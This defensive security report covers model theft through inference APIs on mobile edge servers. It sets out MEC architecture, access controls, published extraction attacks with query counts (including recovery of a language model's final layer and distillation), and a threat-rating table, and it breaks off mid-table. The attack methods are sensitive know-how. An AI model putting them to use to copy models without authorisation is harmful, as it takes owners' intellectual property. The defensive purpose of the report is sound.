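# Securing inference APIs on mobile edge servers against model theft

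## What a mobile edge server does and what can be stolen from it

A mobile edge server is a computer at or near a mobile network's base stations, or at one of the operator's regional sites, that runs applications for nearby phones, cameras and vehicles. Running an application there instead of in a cloud provider's distant data centre shortens the distance each request travels and keeps bulky data such as video off long-distance links. Operators have begun to put machine-learning models on these servers. A device sends an input, such as a photograph, to a model and receives its answer through a network interface called an inference API.

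Each answer also reveals a little about the model, and a caller who collects enough answers can train a second model to imitate the first. Researchers call this model extraction. Whether an outsider can do this depends largely on who may call the API, how often they may call it, and whether anyone reviews the call logs. On a mobile edge server, several companies may share responsibility for these controls, and each can easily assume that another is handling them.

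The standardised form of edge computing in mobile networks is multi-access edge computing (MEC), which ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, has been specifying since 2014. *5G Multi-access Edge Computing* (Nencioni, Garroppo and Olimid, 2023) describes an architecture with about a dozen components, three of which are involved in a request for recognition. The MEC host supplies computing power, storage and networking, and runs the applications as virtual machines. The MEC platform is software on the host that, among other things, applies the rules for routing traffic to an application. The orchestrator oversees all the hosts. It checks the integrity and authenticity of a new application package, picks a suitable host and has the application started there. It can later stop the application or move it to another host. Its check on the package does not determine who may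 call the application once it is running. ETSI has revised the architecture since that survey, and the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists version 4.1.1 as the latest in May 2025.

### One photograph, from phone to model and back

Suppose a company sells an app that identifies car parts for mechanics. It trained the recognition model on its own catalogue of photographs, and it rents space on an operator's edge server so that answers come back quickly. A mechanic points a phone at a corroded lump of metal and takes a picture. The picture then passes these stops:

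| Stop | Who usually runs it | What that party can check about the caller |
|---|---|---|
| App on the phone | Application developer | The user's sign-in |
| Radio and core network | Network operator | The SIM and its subscription |
| Local exit towards the edge site | Network operator | Which subscriber's connection the traffic belongs to |
| API gateway | Developer, or the operator or a cloud partner on the developer's behalf | The key or token, what it permits, how often the caller has used it |
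| Inference server | Developer or cloud partner | Often only a network address, unless somebody configures more |
| Model | Developer, or whoever licensed the model to the developer | Nothing |

The app shrinks the photograph, puts it in an encrypted web request and attaches a credential, typically a token that the developer's sign-in service issued earlier. The operator has already authenticated the phone. In a 5G core network, as Nencioni and colleagues explain, one function manages authentication and another generates the credentials and handles access authorisation. This check establishes only that a valid SIM has joined the network, so an attacker's prepaid SIM passes it as easily as the mechanic's. The developer does not learn the outcome unless the operator has arranged to share it.

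The base station hands the traffic to a user plane function, the component that forwards subscribers' data. This component can sit at a central site for ordinary internet use, but for edge computing the operator places one close to the radio network. The MEC platform then uses the core's policy function to steer requests for the car-parts application to the local host, an arrangement called local breakout. The operator can tell whose connection the packets belong to, but encryption hides the photograph and the API operation, and the traffic bypasses any security equipment that the operator keeps only at its central sites. ETSI's deployment scenarios put the host at the base station, at a transmission node, at a point where the network gathers traffic from many base stations, or in the same data centre as the core. The 5G architecture often treats the host as an external data network, much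 like an internet site, so the core delivers packets to it and the application determines what happens next.

The photograph should next reach an API gateway, a program that receives every request for the application and either forwards or rejects it. The gateway is the first point on the network where anyone can tie the photograph to an account with the developer and to a particular model. Edge sites do not automatically include one. In *On the implementation of an ETSI MEC using open-source solutions*, Raissi, Ranaivo Rakotondravelona and colleagues (2022) planned a platform for connected vehicles and proposed using the open-source gateway Zuul to control access to the API, in addition to the security that ETSI's own components could offer. They designed it for one project and did not test it against attackers, but their proposal suggests that adding a gateway is left to whoever builds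 the system.

The inference server sits behind the gateway. This software holds the model in memory, converts the photograph to numbers, runs the model on them and packages the output. Many inference servers will answer any well-formed request that reaches them, which is reasonable behind a gateway but a poor design if the server's own port is open to the network. The same software may also have management endpoints, which are API addresses for listing, loading, copying or deleting models. The model is a file of weights, the numbers that training produced, and it computes an answer for any input. Here the answer might be "brake caliper", together with confidence scores, the probabilities that the model assigns to each part in the catalogue. The reply goes back by the same route, so the gateway can still act on it, for instance by removing the scores.

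Other MEC applications, as well as phones, might call the model. An authorised application can use services that others on the platform offer, so an insurer's damage-estimation program on the same host might call the car-parts model directly. Such a call does not use the radio network, and it passes through the gateway only if somebody has routed it that way. The inference API is also separate from the APIs that ETSI defines for MEC. Raissi and colleagues list several of these, which give authorised applications information about radio conditions, the location of devices and the identity of users' equipment. The inference API, which takes in photographs, belongs to the car-parts company, and the company sets its access rules.

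### What operators were running in 2026

Real deployments so far look rather different from the car-parts app. AT&T, the US operator, has worked with the network supplier Cisco and the chip maker Nvidia on video analysis at its Discovery District, a four-block entertainment area in Dallas. Cameras send video across AT&T's network to Nvidia processors, where models flag spills, obstructions and perimeter anomalies in near real time. According to Fierce Network's *AT&T, Cisco put AI Grid to work at the network edge*, AT&T provides the network and enforces access policy. Cisco provides the mobile packet core, orchestration, routing and security layer, and manages the facilities that house the processors. Nvidia supplies the hardware and vision language models, which can answer questions in words about what a camera sees. Linker Vision supplies the application.

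The processors sit beside the packet core, at a regional site rather than on a mast, so this is the most centralised of ETSI's four locations. ABI Research's *NVIDIA Launches AI Grid Initiative with AT&T, Comcast, and Other Major Telcos* counts six such sites in the United States and calls the deployment live. Accounts differ on how far along it was. Fierce Network wrote of "production", but the companies' own announcement, carried in IoT Now's *AT&T leads industry collaboration with Cisco and NVIDIA* (2026), refers to a completed demonstration in Dallas and a pilot with TanMar, an oilfield services firm, at Eunice, Louisiana. The pilot covers licence plate recognition, intrusion detection and the monitoring of restricted areas. A later article, Fierce Network's *AT&T: Enterprises are starting to show interest in edge compute*, also says that AT&T and Cisco "demonstrated" the system in March,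 so it was probably still at the demonstration and pilot stage.

T-Mobile US has tried running AI applications closer to the radio equipment. Atri reports in *NVIDIA, Telecom Leaders Build AI Grids to Optimize Inference on Distributed Networks*, a post on Nvidia's blog, that developers were piloting smart-city, industrial and retail applications with the operator, and presents cell sites and switching offices as places to run them. One trial used AI-RAN, in which the same computers handle radio signals and AI models. According to a machine-written summary of an announcement by Nokia, the equipment supplier, the partners ran models on site at Dignity Health Sports Park, a stadium. One set of models counted vehicles and free parking spaces from camera video. Another gave delivery robots from Serve Robotics perception and speech, with responses about twice as fast as from a cloud server.

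How much of this will spread is disputed. In an April column, *AI grid may be the next telecoms arms race*, the analyst Mavrakis (2026) found no strong case in latency or cost for putting graphics processors at the edge, except for "physical AI" such as robots and cameras, and expected a gradual rollout towards 6G. By October, Nokia's chief executive was calling AI-RAN nearly ready for commercial deployment, according to *Nokia says AI-RAN nears commercial deployment as radio networks grow 10%* (Tomás, 2026). The Finnish operator Elisa had by then run voice calls, mobile data and AI workloads together on AI-RAN. Telecompaper's *Nvidia updates on AI-RAN telco projects at Berlin event* reports that this was a field call and that the AI workload was a vision application. *Bullish Nvidia proclaims AI-RAN work with Nokia as EMEA telcos pile in* (Blackman, 2026) also lists Deutsche Telekom, Orange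 and BT, along with nine operators in Europe, the Middle East and Africa that were working on distributed AI infrastructure. Nvidia and Nokia both sell the equipment, so their optimism deserves some scepticism, but enough operators are involved to take it seriously.

In the Dallas and stadium systems, cameras and robots installed by a known company call the models, which makes a closed list of permitted callers practical. A phone app open to the public has no such list. AT&T says it aims to bring four or five more software providers onto its platform, each with its own devices and users. The announcement carried by IoT Now includes promises of "zero-trust security", meaning that a device or user must establish its right to access wherever it is on the network, and of private pathways from the device through the network edge to the cloud. It does not describe how the inference API identifies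 a caller or how many queries one caller may send, and resistance to extraction depends on both.

### What each check does to the photograph

Authentication establishes who the caller is. When the mechanic's request arrives, the gateway verifies the token and matches it to an account, such as account 4817 at a garage in Leeds. The gateway rejects any request without a valid token. The operator's SIM check happened earlier and for another purpose. It authenticates only the phone line, so a developer who relies on it doesn't know which customer is calling.

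Authorisation determines which models and operations that caller may use. Account 4817 may submit photographs to the car-parts model, but it may not query the company's unreleased model for lorries or call a management endpoint that copies models. A gateway that authenticates every caller correctly still fails at authorisation if it lets any valid token reach every address behind it.

A rate limit caps how many requests one caller may make in a given time. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments*, write it as

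Rate(*Q*, *t*) ≤ *B*(*t*),

where *Q* is the set of queries in the time window *t* and *B*(*t*) is the number that the defender allows in that window, the query budget. The length of the window matters more than it may seem. A cap of 60 requests a minute would never inconvenience the mechanic, who sends perhaps 40 photographs in a day, but it lets a patient program send 86,400 in the same day. A cap on the minute protects the server from overload; to restrain copying, the developer has to set a budget over days or months as well.

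Query auditing means recording queries and analysing them for signs of extraction. The mechanic's photograph goes through unchanged, and the log keeps the account, the time, the model and some record of the picture and the answer. Signs of extraction appear only across a series of queries. A garage sends pictures of whatever broke that week, while somebody building a copy might work through the whole parts catalogue or send images that look like no car part at all. Auditing only detects extraction afterwards, unless the developer connects it to a system that can slow or suspend the account.

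The last three controls depend heavily on authentication. If the gateway cannot tell callers apart, it has no account to attach permissions, a count or a history to. It can use network addresses instead, but many phones may share an address, and an attacker can use several.

### Four different losses

People use "model theft" loosely for at least four things that can go wrong at an inference API, and the remedies differ.

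The first is a copy made by querying. The attacker sends inputs, records the answers and trains a substitute model on them. Zhao and colleagues note that some attackers want the exact parameters, while others settle for a model that behaves much like the original. The car-parts company's model would go on working and each request in its logs would look ordinary, but a competitor would have a similar product without the cost of assembling the catalogue.

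Taking the weights file directly is quicker. If a management endpoint lets callers export a model, or if the storage behind the inference server is open, an attacker can get the original in one download, with none of the errors of an imitation. A daily cap on photographs does not prevent this. The defences are authorisation and keeping management endpoints off the network that customers can reach.

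Compute hijacking is the use of someone else's exposed model server for free processing. The hijacker wants the model's answers and doesn't plan to train anything on them. The car-parts model is an unlikely victim because few outsiders need brake calipers identified. A general language model is much more attractive, and Atri describes operators bringing those to edge sites too. The owner pays for the extra processing, and legitimate users wait longer. Raissi and colleagues point out that edge clusters suffer more from floods of traffic because their computing capacity is limited, and a hijacker who sends many requests could have much the same effect. In a log, hijacking and extraction may both appear as one caller sending far too many requests, so volume alone won't distinguish them.

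Leaked user data differs from the other harms because the victims are the people in the pictures. Photographs might escape from a log, a cache or a badly separated customer account while the model stays safe. At a site that reads licence plates, like TanMar's, this could be the most serious of the four harms. Zhao and colleagues warn that extracting a model can expose its training data as well. Auditing can add to the risk, because a developer who stores every query to catch a thief also builds up a collection of customers' photographs that somebody else may want to steal.

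This report mainly covers copying a model by querying it. It also covers direct theft of the weights file where the same API allows it. It excludes models stored on phones, because the phone's owner already has the file. It also excludes attacks that need physical access to the hardware, such as inferring a model's structure from a chip's power consumption.

That last exclusion removes much of what researchers call "edge". The survey by Zhao and colleagues associates edge computing mainly with physical access, power analysis and electromagnetic emissions, and it assigns attacks through API queries to the cloud. Its edge category is meant for small devices with batteries and little memory. A mobile edge server is a shared machine that strangers reach over the network through an API, so for theft by querying it is much more like the survey's cloud services. Findings from cloud APIs should therefore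 apply reasonably well to what a model's answers reveal. They are a weaker guide to who can reach the model, since that depends on the operator, the developer and the partner at the particular site.

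## How theft by querying works and how many queries it takes

Researchers have tested theft by querying on cloud services, usually against models they had trained themselves, and on their own machines. None of the experiments below ran against an operator's edge server.

Call the target model *M*. An attacker who can make *B* queries chooses inputs *x*₁ to *x_B*, sends each one to the inference API and stores it with the answer. This produces a set of pairs:

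*T* = {(*x*₁, *M*(*x*₁)), …, (*x_B*, *M*(*x_B*))}

The attacker then looks for a substitute model *M′* that minimises the average disagreement with the target over those pairs:

(1/*B*) Σ ℓ(*M′*(*xᵢ*), *M*(*xᵢ*))

Here ℓ is a loss function that increases with the difference between the two answers. If the API returns only a label, ℓ penalises the substitute for preferring a different one. If the API returns confidence scores, ℓ compares the two full lists of probabilities. *A Framework for the Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) defines extraction in essentially this way, and adds that the attacker wants to query only a small fraction of the available inputs, because each query costs something. This is ordinary supervised training, except that the target supplies the labels, so the attacker doesn't have to pay people to label each picture.

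A copy can be good in two senses. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a review of 47 papers on stealing image classifiers, give the standard definitions. Over *N* test inputs with correct answers *y*,

accuracy = (number of inputs where *M′*(*x*) = *y*) / *N*

fidelity = (number of inputs where *M′*(*x*) = *M*(*x*)) / *N*

Suppose the car-parts model names the right part in 90% of photographs. A substitute that copies every answer, including the mistakes, has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. A substitute that is also 90% accurate but errs on different photographs agrees with the original on only 80% of them, so its fidelity is 80%. A competitor who wants to sell a parts-recognition app could use either equally well. Somebody who wants to find pictures that fool the original needs the first, because the copy has to fail on the same pictures.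 Published results use both measures, so a fidelity of 85% can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 85%.

The attacker trains the copy to agree with the target model on the inputs the attacker sent, but fidelity is agreement on the inputs that real users send. Most of the methods below are attempts to overcome this difficulty with as few queries as possible.

### The simplest case, in three queries

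For some models the attacker needs no training at all, only algebra. Logistic regression is a common way to answer a yes-or-no question from a few numbers. It multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1. With two features the formula is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*))

The attacker wants *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b*. They can reverse the squeezing by taking the log-odds of the probability, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which equal the original total *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*. Each answer therefore gives a linear equation in the three unknowns, and well-chosen inputs make the equations trivial to solve.

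| Input (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | *b* = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | *w*₁ + *b* = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | *w*₂ + *b* = −0.5 |

So the bias is −1 and the weights are 2 and 0.5. The attacker now owns the model and can predict answers it has never given. For the input (1, 1) the total is 1.5, so the API ought to return 0.818, and a fourth query would confirm it. (The log-odds above are rounded. Three decimal places in the probabilities actually give weights of 1.999 and 0.502, which is close enough for most purposes.)

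*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that the same argument works for any number of features. A model with *d* features has *d* + 1 unknowns, and *d* + 1 queries recover them provided the inputs are linearly independent, which random inputs almost always are. Across the paper's yes-or-no test models, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The attacker can prepare all the inputs beforehand and submit them as one batch. The number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the training set, because a model trained on a million labelled records still has only *d* + 1 unknowns.

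### What worked on Amazon and BigML in 2016

Tramèr and colleagues then tried their methods on two commercial services, Amazon Machine Learning and BigML. They trained the target models in their own accounts and queried them only through the public interfaces. Every copy matched its target on all the inputs they tested.

Amazon used logistic regression. Copying a model that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents. Copying one that predicted income from census data took 1,485 queries and cost fifteen cents. The second was harder because Amazon sorted numerical inputs such as age into bins before the model saw them, and did not publish the boundaries. The researchers found each boundary by changing one input a little at a time and looking for a jump in the returned probability. Once they knew the bins, they could solve the equations as easily as before,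 so the hidden preprocessing only increased the number of queries needed.

BigML used decision trees, which have no weights to solve for. A tree applies a series of tests to the input ("is the size above 40?", "is the colour red?"), and each route through the tests ends at a leaf with a label and a confidence value. The attacker uses that pair to identify the leaf. Starting from one input, the attacker varies a single feature until the pair changes, halves the interval repeatedly to locate the threshold, and then does the same for the next feature. Each new pair reveals another part of the tree to explore.

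BigML also accepted inputs with missing features. When the tree reached a node that needed a missing feature, the service stopped and answered from that node, which let an attacker map the tree from the top down, one layer at a time. For a credit-risk tree with 26 leaves, incomplete inputs cut the number of queries from 1,722 to 1,150. A tree built on survey answers took 4,013 queries. In a simulation of the same service, a tax-data tree with 318 leaves took 101,057 queries without incomplete inputs and 29,609 with them. An API that serves decision trees at an edge site and accepts malformed or partial requests may therefore reveal more than its designers intended.

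Much the same equation-solving works on neural networks with a single hidden layer, although the equations are no longer linear and the solver can settle on a wrong solution. One such network had 2,225 unknown parameters. A copy made with 1,112 queries matched it on 98.17% of test inputs, and a copy made with 11,125 queries matched it on 99.96%. Tramèr and colleagues copied a larger model, a simple face-recognition model trained on photographs of 40 people, with 41,216 queries, a tenth of the number of its parameters. They then used the copy to reconstruct recognisable faces of all 40 people, which would have taken about 800,000 queries directly through the API.

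All of these attacks exploited precise confidence values. Without those values, the researchers could still extract models, but some attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

### Why deep networks call for natural images

Equation-solving does not scale to the deep networks that recognise objects in photographs, which have millions of parameters arranged in many layers. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) tried the 2016 approach on such models and got copies that performed no better than chance. Random inputs, which for a photograph classifier are images of coloured static, are a large part of the problem. When Pal and colleagues sent static to a classifier of small photographs, it labelled most of it "frog". Even a hundred thousand such queries give the substitute very little information about other classes, such as ships.

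The remedy is to send real pictures, and they need not be pictures of the right things. In the first version of their work, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, assume an attacker who doesn't know what data trained the target, what its architecture is, or even what its output categories mean. The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker takes a large public image collection. One of those they used holds 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 everyday categories.
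2. The attacker sends a sample of them to the target and records the probabilities that come back.
3. The attacker takes a network already trained on general photographs and continues its training until it reproduces those probabilities.

The targets were four classifiers: one for 256 kinds of object, one for 200 bird species, one for 67 types of indoor scene and one for five grades of diabetic eye disease. Only 1% of the bird species and none of the eye-disease grades appeared as categories in the 1.2 million photographs. Orekondy and colleagues nevertheless report that random images from an unrelated collection gave a copy that performed well, and that it could have a different architecture from the original. They also made what they call a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis API for as little as $30.

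A picture of a sofa can help an attacker copy a bird classifier because of the scores the target returns. The target might assign the sofa 30% to one brown species and 20% to another, which reveals the textures and shapes it associates with each. Starting from a pretrained network also makes copying much easier, since that network can already recognise edges, fur and feathers and only has to learn how the target groups them. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) states that the attack requires both a complete list of probabilities for every query and a publicly available pretrained network. Public networks are easy to get, but whoever configures the API decides whether it returns the complete list.

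Random sampling wastes queries. A bird classifier may receive thousands of dog pictures that add little after the first few hundred. Orekondy and colleagues therefore also tested an adaptive version, which favours image categories that the target labels with high confidence, that produce a variety of labels, or for which the copy's outputs still differ from the target's. It improved efficiency in some settings. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses the method as one of two standard attacks.

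### Choosing the next query

*ACTIVETHIEF* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) took query selection further and, more usefully for a defender, measured fidelity, which it calls agreement, at a series of fixed query budgets. The attacker has 120,000 unlabeled public photographs and uses up the budget over ten rounds. In the first round, the attacker sends randomly chosen photographs, using a tenth of the budget. After each round, the attacker trains a substitute model on the answers, runs the remaining photographs through it without querying the target, and uses the results to choose the next batch. The best selection rules prefer photographs close to the boundary between two answers and avoid near-duplicates of those already sent.

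The targets returned only labels. After 30,000 queries, the substitute agreed with a classifier of handwritten digits (trained on the MNIST dataset) on 98.18% of test images. Agreement was 86.71% for German road signs and 78.36% for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories such as ships and frogs. With 30,000 sentences from Wikipedia as queries, the method also reached 82.90% agreement with a classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative.

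At 30,000 queries, choosing at random from the same photographs reached 97.36% on digits, 83.84% on road signs and 76.82% on CIFAR-10, and clever selection added only one to three percentage points. At 10,000 queries, it added four or five points for digits and road signs. The volume of natural images accounted for most of the copy's performance, so a defence that only recognises sophisticated query selection would miss an attacker who uploads a public dataset in random order.

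Hiding the architecture is also weak protection. In the 2019 version, Pal and colleagues paired targets and substitutes of three different sizes, using the whole public dataset. For their mid-sized CIFAR-10 target, agreement was 81.57% with a substitute of the same design, 80.66% with a smaller one and 81.80% with a larger one. A mismatch lowered agreement more on some tasks, by up to about twelve points on photographs of clothing, but it never prevented extraction.

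### Attacks with no real images

Some attackers may have no suitable pictures, which is unlikely for ordinary photographs but plausible for, say, an unusual industrial sensor. Two attacks from around 2021, MAZE and DFME (data-free model extraction), work without real data. They train a second network, the generator, to produce artificial inputs on which the substitute and the target disagree. The substitute learns from the target's answers to these inputs, the generator finds new disagreements, and the cycle repeats.

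To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how the target's answer would change if the image changed slightly. The model's owner can calculate this from its parameters, but an outsider has to estimate it by sending slightly altered images and comparing the answers, which takes many more queries. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) puts the number at millions, compared with thousands for *Knockoff Nets*. In their review, Oliynyk and colleagues also found that attacks that rely on artificial data usually take millions of queries to converge, which is at least 100 for every image in the target's training set.

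An attacker without real images also has trouble knowing when to stop. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) points out that such an attacker has no data to test the substitute model on. The substitute's accuracy rises and falls during the attack, so an attacker who stops at an arbitrary moment may end up with a poor version. The paper's method, MetaDFME, reduces these swings, so attackers can expect this problem to shrink.

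The number of queries needed is also falling. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) replaced the specially trained generator with off-the-shelf text-to-image generators. The attacker makes realistic synthetic images and trains the substitute on them before querying the target. On a standard set of small photographs, the substitute reached 84.22% accuracy with 10,000 queries and 87.8% with 200,000. It is debatable whether this is still "data-free", since the generators themselves learned from huge numbers of real photographs, and Oliynyk and colleagues make the same objection to the category in general. The label matters little to a defender, though. A query budget based on attackers needing millions of synthetic images is already out of date for any subject that public image generators can draw.

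### Language models: one layer exactly, or the behaviour roughly

With language models, people use "extraction" for two very different things.

One attack recovers part of the model exactly. A language model turns the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, and its last layer multiplies that list by a large matrix *W* to produce a score for each of the *V* words or word fragments in its vocabulary. *V* may be 100,000 or more, while *h* is typically a few thousand. Because every list of scores is *W* times a list of only *h* numbers, all the score lists lie in an *h*-dimensional subspace of a *V*-dimensional space, whatever the queries. An attacker who collects somewhat more than *h* complete score lists can find that subspace with standard linear algebra. The attacker then knows *h*, which is the subspace's dimension, and can work out *W* up to a change of coordinates that can't be determined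 from the scores alone.

Carlini and colleagues recovered partial weights of production language models in 2024, and *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) counts their work among the technical foundations of today's extraction threat. A successful attack yields one layer out of dozens, which reveals the model's size and may help in planning other attacks, but cannot answer a question by itself. The attack also depends on scores, which an API may not return. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security of language models offered as services, points out that the interface determines what a caller can observe: the text, perhaps the probabilities of the leading candidates, and the response time.

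An attacker can imitate a language model using only the text of its replies, which serve as training data for another model. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites work that achieved performance similar to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, with minimal resources. Commercial developers now worry about distillation campaigns that spread their queries over many accounts.

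It is hard to say how many queries imitation takes. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) ran four imitation attacks with budgets from 100 to 10,000 queries and measured the change from the smallest budget. More queries did not reliably produce a better copy. Capability stayed level for the simplest attack, which trains directly on the target's replies, and improved slightly for one that also trains on preferences between replies. It fell for the other two, in one case most sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 queries. At the largest budget, the two attacks that had kept their capability also lost a good deal of fidelity and output quality.

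The experiment shows that a defender can learn much less from counting queries to a language model than from counting queries to an image classifier, because the outcome depends so heavily on which questions the attacker asks and how the attacker trains on the replies. It doesn't show that 100 queries are enough to steal a language model. The substitute was already a working language model before the attack, and much of what it can do afterwards comes from its earlier training. The comparison also starts at 100 queries, so it can't show how much the first 100 contributed.

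### The counts side by side

The services in the rows before 2025 have since changed, and the image classifiers tested were small by present standards. Oliynyk and colleagues note that none of the 47 papers they reviewed attacked the more advanced architectures, such as vision transformers, that performed best on CIFAR-10. The older figures are still the clearest measurements of how results improve with the query budget.

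| Attack and year | Target | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation-solving, Tramèr and colleagues, 2016 | Logistic regression on Amazon: digits; income | 650; 1,485 | 100% fidelity on tested inputs |
| Path-finding, Tramèr and colleagues, 2016 | Decision trees on BigML: credit risk; survey | 1,150; 4,013 | 100% fidelity on tested inputs |
| Equation-solving, Tramèr and colleagues, 2016 | Neural network with 2,225 parameters | 11,125 | 99.96% fidelity |
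| *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy and colleagues, 2018 | Image classifiers with 5 to 256 categories; a commercial API | Thousands | Well-performing copies; the API for about $30 |
| ActiveThief, labels only, Pal and colleagues, 2020 | Handwritten digits | 10,000; 30,000 | 95.80%; 98.18% fidelity |
| The same | Road signs | 10,000; 30,000 | 72.71%; 86.71% fidelity |
| The same | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10,000; 30,000 | 64.20%; 78.36% fidelity |
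| MAZE and DFME, about 2021 | Image classifiers | Millions | Copies made without real images |
| Diffusion-generated images, 2025 | Small photographs | 10,000; 200,000 | 84.22%; 87.8% accuracy |
| Four imitation attacks, 2026 | Language models | 100 to 10,000 | No steady gain with more queries |

### Why a narrow model is cheaper to copy

The models that suit an edge site tend to do one job, such as counting vehicles, spotting a spill or identifying a brake caliper. Such a model usually takes fewer queries to copy than a general one, because fidelity is averaged over only the inputs that matter to the task. If those inputs are all photographs of car parts, the substitute has to match the original only on those. A general language model's inputs aren't limited in this way, so no manageable set of queries covers what it can do.

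Models that do harder tasks are also harder to copy. Using the same method and 10,000 queries for each task, Pal and colleagues got 95.80% agreement on digits but only 64.20% on CIFAR-10. Oliynyk and colleagues found that, across the literature, attacks on digit classifiers generally do better than attacks on classifiers for more complex datasets. One attack that used noise as its queries worked on digits but failed completely on CIFAR-10.

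However, the number of categories is a poor guide to how hard a model is to copy. The road-sign classifier has 43 categories and CIFAR-10 has ten, yet the road signs were easier to copy at every query budget. This is probably because governments standardise road signs, while the frogs in CIFAR-10 can look very different from one another. Many edge tasks resemble road signs because the cameras are fixed, the lighting and angle vary little, and the objects are manufactured.

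An attacker who knows the task can also find relevant inputs. The car-parts company's competitors, for example, have their own catalogues. Such data covers the right subject but doesn't come from the owner's collection. Oliynyk and colleagues consider this perhaps the most practical scenario for image classifiers, and the one researchers have studied least. Most published query counts therefore come from attackers with either unrelated pictures or data unrealistically close to the original. An informed competitor would fall somewhere between the two.

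This evidence is indirect, because the classifier experiments compare one narrow model with another, and the language model experiments measure success too differently for the two sets of results to be compared. There are also exceptions in both directions. A narrow model may depend on rare and subtle cases that an attacker would struggle to photograph, such as hairline cracks in a pressure valve. And an attacker may want only one ability of a general model. Somebody who asks a vision language model only about spills on floors could end up with a decent spill detector.

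### A working figure of 50,000 queries

Anyone setting a query limit can reasonably assume that stealing a single image classifier of moderate difficulty takes 50,000 queries.

Oliynyk and colleagues found that most experiments on image classifiers used fewer than 50,000 queries, with an especially large number using between 10,000 and 50,000. The attacks typically used between 0.01 and 1 query for each image in the target model's training set. CIFAR-10, the dataset most often used to train the target models, has 50,000 images for training and validation.

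In the ActiveThief experiments, Pal and colleagues also trained substitutes on their entire public dataset of 120,000 images, and reached 84.99% agreement on CIFAR-10 and 93.68% on road signs. If agreement rises by an equal amount with each doubling between 30,000 and 120,000 queries, that budget of 50,000 would give roughly 81% and 89%. Each estimate rests on only two data points, but a competitor could use a copy with that level of agreement, even one obtained from an API that returns only labels.

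A model can be stolen with fewer queries than this figure. Published query counts reflect how many queries researchers chose to make, as Oliynyk and colleagues stress, and an attack may have converged well before the last one. An attacker can largely copy a digit classifier with 10,000 queries, and may need no more than a hundred for a logistic regression on sensor readings. Access to full probabilities also lowers the count for photographs. On CIFAR-10, Pal and colleagues reached 77.29% agreement with 10,000 queries that returned full probabilities, about what 30,000 achieved with labels alone. Good domain images should lower the count further, while an attacker who has neither real images nor a suitable generator could need a hundred times more queries.

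For the car-parts model, a total of 50,000 queries distinguishes a thief from a customer quite well. A program that keeps to 60 requests a minute would send that many in just under 14 hours. The mechanic, who sends 40 photographs a day, would take almost three and a half years.

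## Judging whether an edge server is a likely target

If 50,000 answers are enough to copy a typical image classifier, the owner of a particular server needs to know whether anyone would bother to collect them. That depends on what the model would cost to build independently, how fast an outsider can collect answers, how likely anybody is to notice, and what a copy would let its holder do. Whoever runs or inspects the server can rate each of the four:

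| What to rate | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of building the model independently | Days of work | Weeks or months for a small team | More than a year, or data that nobody can buy |
| Speed of collecting 50,000 answers | Over a month | A day to a month | Under a day |
| Chance of finishing unnoticed | An alarm or a check on each caller's use comes well before the end | Somebody might spot it in a periodic review | Nobody checks, or all callers look alike |
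| Use of a copy | Very little | A rival product, or free use of a paid service | Attacks on a safety or security system, or recovery of personal data |

The motive for theft is the higher of the ratings for cost and use, because either is reason enough to steal. The opportunity is the lower of the ratings for speed and going unnoticed, because a thief needs both. The overall rating is the lower of motive and opportunity. However, if anyone can download the exact model, the motive is low whatever a copy enables. The thresholds are based on judgement rather than a record of past thefts, so an owner with good reasons should change them.

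### What a rival would have to spend

The relevant cost is what a competent rival would have to spend today to match the model, which may be far less than its owner spent. Suppose the car-parts catalogue holds 300,000 photographs, and a technician needs two minutes to take and label each one. A rival starting from nothing would need 10,000 hours of labour, more than five years of one person's work, before training a model. A thief would need 50,000 unlabelled pictures, a modest amount of computing and enough money to pay for the queries.

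The difference isn't always so large. Rivals can start from a public pretrained network too, so only the owner's additions count. If the owner lightly adjusted a free model, a rival might reproduce the changes in a few days. General vision language models also keep improving, and once anyone can rent one that identifies brake calipers well enough, the catalogue is worth much less to a thief. This rating therefore needs repeating from time to time.

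Some data is hard to get at any price, such as years of footage from inside an oilfield or a particular factory. A rival's only practical way to benefit from that data may be to query the model trained on it.

### Whether fast answers make theft easy

An edge server's short response time speeds up model theft but would rarely decide whether a theft goes ahead. An attacker who sends 50,000 photographs, waiting for each answer before sending the next, needs 50,000 × 0.02 = 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) if the server answers in 20 milliseconds, and 10,000 seconds (about 2 hours 47 minutes) if it answers in 200 milliseconds. The attacker can finish in an afternoon at either speed.

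The attacker doesn't have to wait, either. Someone who keeps *c* requests in progress at once collects *N* answers in roughly

*T* = *N* / min(*c*/*L*, *S*, *P*)

seconds, where *L* is the time per answer, *S* is the number of answers per second that the server can compute, and *P* is the number per second that its owner permits. If the owner sets no limit, *P* drops out:

| Server | Requests in progress | Answers per second | Time for 50,000 |
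|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms, one photograph at a time | 1 | 50 | 17 minutes |
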